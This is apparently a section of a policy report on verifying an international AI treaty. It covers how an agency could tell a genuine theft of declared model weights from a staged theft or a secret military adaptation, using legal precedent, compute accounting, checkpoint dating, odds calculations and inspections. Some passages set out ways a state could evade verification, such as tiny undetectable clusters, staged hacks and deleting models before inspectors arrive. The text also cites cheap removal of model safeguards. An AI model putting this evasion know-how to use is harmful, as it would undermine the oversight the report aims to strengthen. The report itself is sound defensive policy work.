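The most severe rule would make a state responsible for every model derived from its declared weights, however the model's developer got them. Claiming theft would be pointless, because the penalty would be the same whether the claim was true or false. The agency would only need to show that the model was derived from the declared weights, not find out who took them.

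General international law doesn't go this far. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main principles in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, including its armed forces, even when they exceed their orders. It is also responsible for the conduct of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct that it later adopts as its own. It is not responsible for a theft simply because it happened on its territory, although it may be responsible for failing to guard the weights if a treaty required it to.

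The Corfu Channel case shows how a court can assign responsibility without knowing who acted. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed 44 sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned approaching ships. The court said that control over territory does not by itself shift the burden of proof, but it allowed a victim that cannot reach the evidence to rely more freely on inference. An AI agency could reason the same way about a state that must have known of a theft and gave no warning, without deciding whether the state was behind it.

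States can agree to stricter rules than the general law. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, for example, a state that launches a satellite must pay for damage it causes on the ground, even if the state was not at fault. The parallel with weights is imperfect, because the launching state chose to put the satellite into orbit, while a victim of theft did not choose to release its model. The convention also requires compensation without treating the damage as a breach of the treaty.

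The strict rule would be unfair to real victims and might also discourage them from reporting. Suppose a derived model surfaces with probability 0.3 and the declaring state always receives the full penalty of 100. A victim that hid the theft would expect to lose 0.3 × (50 + 100) = 45. If it reported at k = 8, it would expect to lose 13 + 30 = 43, so it would slightly prefer to report. But a report would prompt investigators to search for copies. If the search raised the chance of finding a derived model to 0.4, the victim would expect to lose 13 + 40 = 53 by reporting, so it would hide the theft.

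A rival could also exploit the rule by stealing a state's weights, adapting them and leaving the result where inspectors would find it. The victim would lose its model and then be penalized for diversion.

A narrower rule would avoid most of this. A state would be fully responsible for any undeclared derived model held by its own forces or agencies, whether they had made, bought or captured it. That fits the general law, because armed forces are organs of the state, and it means the state could not excuse itself by saying that a military unit got the model from a thief. Forces that captured a stolen model in good faith could declare it within a few days of learning what it was. If an unknown party held the model, the state would have to report what it knew and help trace the copy, and it might owe compensation if it had neglected required security measures.

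A state might try to avoid the narrower rule by working through an armed group or a friendly company. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for everything the Contra rebels did in Nicaragua, although it had financed, trained and armed them, because the evidence did not show that it controlled the particular operations. The treaty could partly close this gap by treating the transfer of declared weights to such a group or company as diversion in itself. The agency would then have to prove that the state transferred the weights, and the state would probably say they were stolen.

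## Testing a claimed theft against secret military use

A state that reports a theft of weights may be telling the truth, lying or mistaken. It may also be reporting a real theft while hiding its own adaptation of the weights. No treaty or published draft explains how to tell these cases apart, so the explanations, tests and odds below are original to this report unless a source is cited.

### Four explanations

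An inquiry has to find out two things: whether a thief took the weights, and whether the state secretly adapted them. The possible answers give four explanations:

- **Real theft.** A thief took the weights, and the state did nothing forbidden.
- **Staged theft.** There was no thief. The state diverted the weights and calls the diversion a theft.
- **Records error.** Neither happened. Somebody copied or sent a file and failed to record it.
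- **Exploited theft.** A thief took the weights, and the state also made a secret adaptation, which it blames on the thief.

| Evidence | Real theft | Staged theft | Records error | Exploited theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access records | Signs of an intruder or a misused account, perhaps partly erased | Similar signs, left by the state's own people | Ordinary authorised access | Signs of an intruder, plus separate access by the state |
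| Copy ledger | Books match the count | Books match the count, or a copy listed as deleted survives | A missing or wrong entry | Same as a staged theft |
| Outbound-data ledger | Unexplained transfer to an outside address | The same, or a transfer to a military site labelled as routine | Transfer fits an approved job that nobody labelled | Possibly two transfers |
| Unexplained computation at military sites | None | Some | None | Some |
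| Staff testimony | Separate accounts of an unwelcome surprise | Few people know much, and their accounts sound rehearsed or conflict | Somebody remembers making the copy | Security staff describe a real break-in, while a few military engineers know of the adaptation |
| Foreign intelligence | Traces of a thief or a buyer | No trace of a thief, perhaps reports of a military project | Nothing | Traces of both |
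| Derived model | Held by outsiders, from weights no newer than the theft | Held by the state's forces or a proxy, possibly from newer weights | None | One held by each, possibly from different checkpoints |

An exploited theft is the easiest of the four to miss. Confirming a break-in doesn't show what the state did with its own copy, but investigators who confirm one will be tempted to close the case. The two ledgers don't help much, since neither would record an officer carrying a drive to a military site. Evidence about the state's own conduct has to come mainly from its military computers, the people who use them, and the derived model if anyone finds it.

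### Looking for unexplained computation

A state could run a secret adaptation on a military cluster that inspectors already know about, or on one that they don't.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting" for known clusters. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check it, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. This works much better for large training runs than for fine-tuning. A cluster of 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let 16 chips run for a week unreported, which uses 2,688 chip-hours, or 0.4 percent of the total. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6 percent of the cluster's work to notice a gap of that size.

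Electricity meters have the same weakness. Wasil and colleagues think that inspectors could roughly estimate a site's computing from its energy use, but that such estimates may reveal only large violations.

Unknown clusters are harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how the outward signs of a computing site fade as it shrinks. They measure size in H100-equivalents, meaning the capacity of that many Nvidia H100 chips. The last row of this table extends their figures to a sixteen-chip cluster:

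| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |
| 16 | 16 kW | Nothing distinctive |

In the one satellite study behind Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, a computer program found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. They warn that a single study can't establish the size of the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better than published research. But the study also assumed that nobody was hiding data centres. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that a state can disguise a data centre as an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries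 and staff attract no attention. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers clusters below eight H100s effectively undetectable.

Tracing chips from the factory might help, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million AI chips have no known owner, enough for more than 60,000 16-chip clusters.

A military adaptation might need very few chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Turning a model without safeguards into a useful military planner would presumably take more work. Storing a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills the memory of 25 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes apiece, and running it takes additional memory. Even so, a few dozen chips is far closer to an undetectable number than to 10,000.

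Inspectors who find unexplained computation learn more than inspectors who find none. Suppose they would notice signs of a secret adaptation in 30 percent of cases where a state had adapted the model, and would mistakenly see such signs in 5 percent of cases where it had not. Finding signs would then multiply the odds of an adaptation by six. Finding none would lower the odds by only about a quarter, because a clean result would be 70 percent likely if the state had adapted the model and 95 percent likely if it had not.

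### Witnesses and tips

Whistleblowers may reveal secret military use that technical monitoring misses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and treats teams this large as a source of possible whistleblowers. But it covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. A dozen officers could fine-tune a finished model, and Wasil and colleagues list keeping the organisation small as one way to defeat a whistleblower scheme.

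Scher proposes interviews with researchers and officials, following the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to question a facility's staff. To guard against misconduct, he suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview. That safeguard would undermine an inquiry into secret military use, because a military engineer is unlikely to describe a secret project with a government observer in the room. It would be better to have a lawyer chosen by the witness attend instead. Scher also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, which would matter a great deal to someone accusing their own armed forces.

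Interviewers should ask for details that a liar would find hard to prepare. Twenty people who lived through a real break-in will remember who was called first, which system went down and what they wrongly suspected, and they will disagree about some of it. Interviews won't expose a break-in that the state staged without telling anyone at the company, because the witnesses would be sincere.

Foreign intelligence has a better record in the nuclear field. According to Baker, the IAEA receives voluntary tips from national agencies and investigates the suspect sites. The older safeguards agreements focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although other countries discovered the weapons programmes, or the states abandoned them, before any produced a weapon. Iraq came close enough to a weapon that governments greatly strengthened the system. An AI agency would depend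 on tips at least as heavily, and many would come from the accused state's rivals. It should use tips to decide where to look, and base its findings on what it observes itself.

### Why the state's own records can't settle it

A good log can show that somebody entered through a contractor's account at two in the morning and sent two terabytes to a rented server abroad, but not who that person worked for.

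A state could stage a convincing theft without forging the log by ordering one of its own hacking units to break into the developer and take the file. Every entry in the log would be true, and the developer's staff would be genuinely alarmed. More detailed logs would record the break-in more accurately but would not show that the state had ordered it.

Evidence helps decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. If signs of an intruder turn up in 80 percent of real thefts and 80 percent of staged ones, finding them does not make a real theft any more or less likely.

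Records held by the agency could be somewhat better evidence. Each site could send the agency a daily hash of its logs, calculated from that day's entries and the previous day's hash. The agency would learn nothing about the contents, but if the state later altered an entry, the hashes from that day on would no longer match the agency's copies. Scher suggests something similar for software, a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's code that inspectors could audit later.

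The chain would catch a state that decided to stage a theft only after somebody found a stray copy, because the state could not insert an intruder into last spring's logs. Suppose half of staged thefts are planned this late, and the other half leave signs of an intruder as often as real thefts do, 80 percent of the time. Signs would then appear in 40 percent of staged thefts, so finding them would halve the odds that the theft was staged. But a state that had planned ahead and sent its hackers in last spring would pass the check.

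Third parties outside the country are more useful, because the state can't give them orders. The owner of the rented server may know who paid for it and where the file went next. A foreign network operator may have recorded the transfer. A trail to a criminal market supports the claim of theft, while a trail back to a government network at home casts serious doubt on it. A capable thief and a capable government would both try to make the trail end at the rented server, so the agency should expect many trails to end there.

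*Verifying International Agreements on AI* offers another way to assign blame. A host government should normally notice a violation on its territory before foreign inspectors do, so its failure to report one could suggest that it was involved. This inference is reasonable, but a prompt report would not rule out the government's involvement.

### A model newer than the theft

The strongest test compares dates. Suppose a state says that intruders took a model on 1 March, while the developer kept training it until June. In September, inspectors obtain a model from the state's armed forces, and a descent test traces it to a checkpoint saved on 1 May. That checkpoint didn't exist in March, so the claimed theft can't explain the military's model, even if the theft happened.

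The test can rule out the stolen copy as the source of the military model, but it can't confirm that the model came from it. If the military model came from a February checkpoint, it could descend from the thief's copy or the state's own, since the thief and the state both had the February weights.

If investigators had the model's file, they could compare it with each dated checkpoint to find the closest match. Long fine-tuning might make neighbouring checkpoints hard to tell apart, and the published experiments on model descent did not test dating a stolen copy, so somebody would have to measure the method's error first.

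If investigators can only query the model, they could adapt the training-order test by Kuditipudi and colleagues, using only texts that the developer trained on after 1 March. A copy that left on 1 March was never trained on those texts in the developer's order, so a clear match would mean that the copy left later. The researchers ran a similar test, comparing models against each pass through the training data separately. In small models trained for ten passes, they could still detect the order of many earlier passes at the end, but not all. A few weeks of training would leave a fainter trace than a whole pass, so the test would need more queries or might fail.

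Developers often fix the order of the data before training starts. A thief who took the data and the planned order along with the weights could continue the training exactly as the developer did and produce a model that appeared to postdate the theft. The developer could prevent this by drawing a new random order after every checkpoint.

The state must not be able to change the dates of its checkpoints. Weights, unlike North Korea's plutonium, can't be dated by examining them, so a state that kept the only copies of its checkpoints could relabel one from May as one from February. The agency should therefore receive a hash of each checkpoint on the day the developer saves it.

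Many declared models will have no later checkpoints, because training has finished. In those cases, the developer could change the hidden mark in its authorised copies every month. A military model carrying June's mark could not have come from a theft in March. This test works only if the mark survives the fine-tuning.

The test depends on the reported date of the theft, which may be wrong. Intruders sometimes stay for months, and a victim may know only when they first got in. If a government reports that date and the thief took the file later, the test will make an honest government look dishonest. The agency should instead ask for the last day on which the intruder could have had access, and measure from that day. A state that is lying would choose the latest date it could, so states should have to give the date before they learn the result of the descent test. The date can be no later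 than the day of the report.

A state that failed the test could reply that there was a second theft. This might be true, since a thief who has found a way in may well use it again. But the state would have to explain why it had not noticed or reported the second theft, and the outbound-data ledger for the later period might be inconsistent with its claim. The agency would still need other evidence before concluding that diversion had occurred.

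A careful state would avoid the problem by adapting only weights older than the theft it meant to claim. The test would then be inconclusive, but it would still limit the state, because the secret model could not benefit from any later training of the original model. The test also requires access to the military model, or at least to its answers.

### Turning two signs into odds

In most inquiries, the agency will have no derived model and will have to weigh weaker evidence. An invented case shows how.

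A state reports a theft. Before looking at the details, the agency thinks that one such report in ten is staged, so the odds of staged to real are 1 to 9. It then learns two things:

- There is unexplained computation at a military site, which is six times likelier if the theft was staged.
- The state refuses inspectors access to the site, which is three times likelier if the theft was staged. (Perhaps 60 percent of guilty states would refuse, and 20 percent of innocent ones.)

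The agency multiplies the odds of 1 to 9 by 6 and then by 3, which gives 18 to 9. The probability that the theft was staged is 18 ÷ (18 + 9), or 67 percent.

That is ample reason to demand an inspection, but it is not proof. If 27 states were in this position, 18 would be lying and nine would be telling the truth, so an agency that punished all 27 would punish nine victims of theft.

The multiplication also assumes that the two signs are independent, which they may not be. A secret site is likely to have unexplained computation and to refuse foreigners access, whatever its computers are doing. If half of the innocent states with unexplained computation would refuse access, compared with 60 percent of the guilty ones, a refusal multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.2.

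If an innocent state could easily explain the computation by showing it to inspectors, a refusal to show it would be more suspicious than usual.

| Assumption | Staged to real | Chance the theft was staged |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent signs | 18 to 9 | 67% |
| Refusal counts 1.2 times | 7.2 to 9 | 44% |
| Refusal adds nothing | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| Refusal counts 5 times | 30 to 9 | 77% |
| Two independent signs, but only one report in 100 is staged | 18 to 99 | 15% |
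| Access granted, no unexplained computation | 0.37 to 9 | 4% |

The starting odds of theft versus secret military use matter as much as the evidence, and nobody has data for them. The nuclear cases are too few and too unrepresentative to supply a figure. The agency should publish the result for a range of starting odds, so that governments can see how much an accusation depends on a guess. It should also use odds less favourable to the state when the state reported the theft only after somebody had found a copy.

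The example leaves out exploited thefts. Suppose they are as common as staged thefts and produce the same two signs equally often. The starting figures are then one staged, one exploited, and nine real but unexploited. After the two signs, they become 18, 18 and 9. The chance that the theft was staged falls to 40 percent, but the chance that the state secretly adapted the model rises to 80 percent. An agency that asked only whether the theft was real would conclude that it probably was, and miss the violation.

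### Getting into a military site

One objection is that armed forces will not let foreign inspectors near their computers, because a cluster that runs an adapted model may also hold war plans, intelligence reports and the model's own weights. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness needed to prove compliance may make a state less secure. They think states could verify rules about computing in data centres after about five years of serious effort, but they expect only limited verification of AI in weapons even then. So inspectors would have a better chance of checking the servers where engineers adapt a model than the drones that later carry it.

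Chemical and nuclear inspections use managed access, in which the state lets inspectors in but controls what they see. The state must still give them enough information to settle the question they came to investigate.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspected state may remove secret papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and let inspectors choose a limited number of rooms at random. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the concern some other way. As Scher notes, a state has no right to refuse such an inspection, but no member has ever requested one. The convention therefore shows that governments will agree to inspections of military sites, but whether they would let the inspectors in is untested.

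Nuclear inspectors have used their power to inspect suspect sites. States that accept an Additional Protocol, an agreement that extends the IAEA's rights beyond declared facilities, may ask to limit inspectors' access to protect sensitive information. This "managed access" must still give the IAEA credible assurance that the site contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Baker reports that inspections of suspect sites happen much more often under these protocols than under the older agreements. In 2015 Iran accepted a more restricted arrangement at Parchin, a military complex, where Iranian staff took the samples under IAEA monitoring. Critics objected to letting the state under suspicion collect the evidence.

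Managed access would only partly carry over to weights. Inspectors could count chips and read power meters while covers hid the screens. Choosing racks at random would be less useful. Sixteen chips fit in one rack, so inspectors who opened 30 of the 100 racks in a hall would have a 30 percent chance of finding the right one. Even if they found it, the job might have ended months earlier.

Testing files would be better than looking at machines. Inspectors could connect an isolated computer, like the one described earlier for descent tests, to the site's storage and check every large file that might hold a model. They would learn only whether any file matched the declared weights.

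The main difficulty is that a state can remove the evidence before inspectors reach it. In a challenge inspection for chemical weapons, more than four days can pass between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site. Chemical residues may survive that long, but an officer can delete a model in minutes or carry it out on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors who found no model on the site's disks could not tell whether the state had removed it or never had it there. Sealed meters, installed when a cluster is first declared, would at least preserve a record of its past activity that the state could not erase after the alarm.

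Governments could avoid much of this trouble by building AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends this because inspections on a base risk exposing other secrets. A treaty could require armed forces to adapt declared models only at separate, declared sites. Finding a model anywhere else would then show a violation, whatever the model's purpose, and inspectors would seldom need to enter a base.

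### From first notice to "unresolved"

The order of an inquiry matters because some evidence disappears quickly and some steps cost much more than others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a ladder of responses to ambiguous findings: requests for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive methods than the rules normally allow, a temporary shutdown of computing clusters, and partial penalties. Adapted to a claimed theft, it might look like this:

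1. **First notice.** The state reports within the deadline and says which model and site are affected, how it found out, and between which dates an intruder could have had access. It need not name a culprit.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** On the same day, the agency orders the site to stop deleting logs, checks them against the hashes it already holds, and asks hosting companies and foreign network operators to keep theirs. It also secures the meter readings from military clusters.
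3. **Rule out a records error.** Staff search for stray copies and match unexplained transfers to approved jobs. This is cheap and needs no access to secrets. Nuclear anomalies usually turn out to be innocent, and most of these probably would too.
4. **Investigate the theft and the state separately.** One team follows the intruder's trail and interviews the developer's staff. Another asks the state to account for its military computing and collects tips from other governments. They should start together, because a state could use the months spent studying a break-in to clean up its own clusters.
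5. **Inspect.** If the odds justify it, the agency asks for managed access to particular sites and particular people. A refusal goes on the record with the state's reasons.
6. **Test any derived model.** The agency runs the descent test and then the date test, using thresholds that it published before the case began. This step moves forward whenever somebody finds a model.
7. **Report a finding.** The agency answers the two questions separately, saying whether there was a theft and whether there was an adaptation.

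The precautionary shutdown should remain exceptional. Turning off the state's declared clusters would stop an adaptation running on them, but it would not stop one running on a hidden cluster, and it would not stop a thief. A real victim of theft would lose its computing as well as its model.

The agency should answer either question with "unresolved" when the evidence fits both a real theft and a false claim. It should also set a deadline, perhaps six months after the first notice, for either reaching a finding or declaring the question unresolved. Without a deadline, a state could delay forever by promising more documents, and a victim might never get an answer.

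A finding of "unresolved" would neither clear the state nor justify the penalty for diversion. The report should list what inspectors checked, what they asked for and didn't get, and which explanations remain possible. A state that had refused access could still face a finding on the refusal itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a treaty could make non-cooperation a procedural violation, and that inspectors could also presume that it indicates a substantive one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The procedural finding is safer because, in the invented case, one in five innocent states would also fail to cooperate.

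The agency would keep the file open and retain the checkpoint hashes, the training order and the log chain. If a derived model turned up on a seized server three years later, or an engineer asked for asylum, investigators could run the date test that same week.
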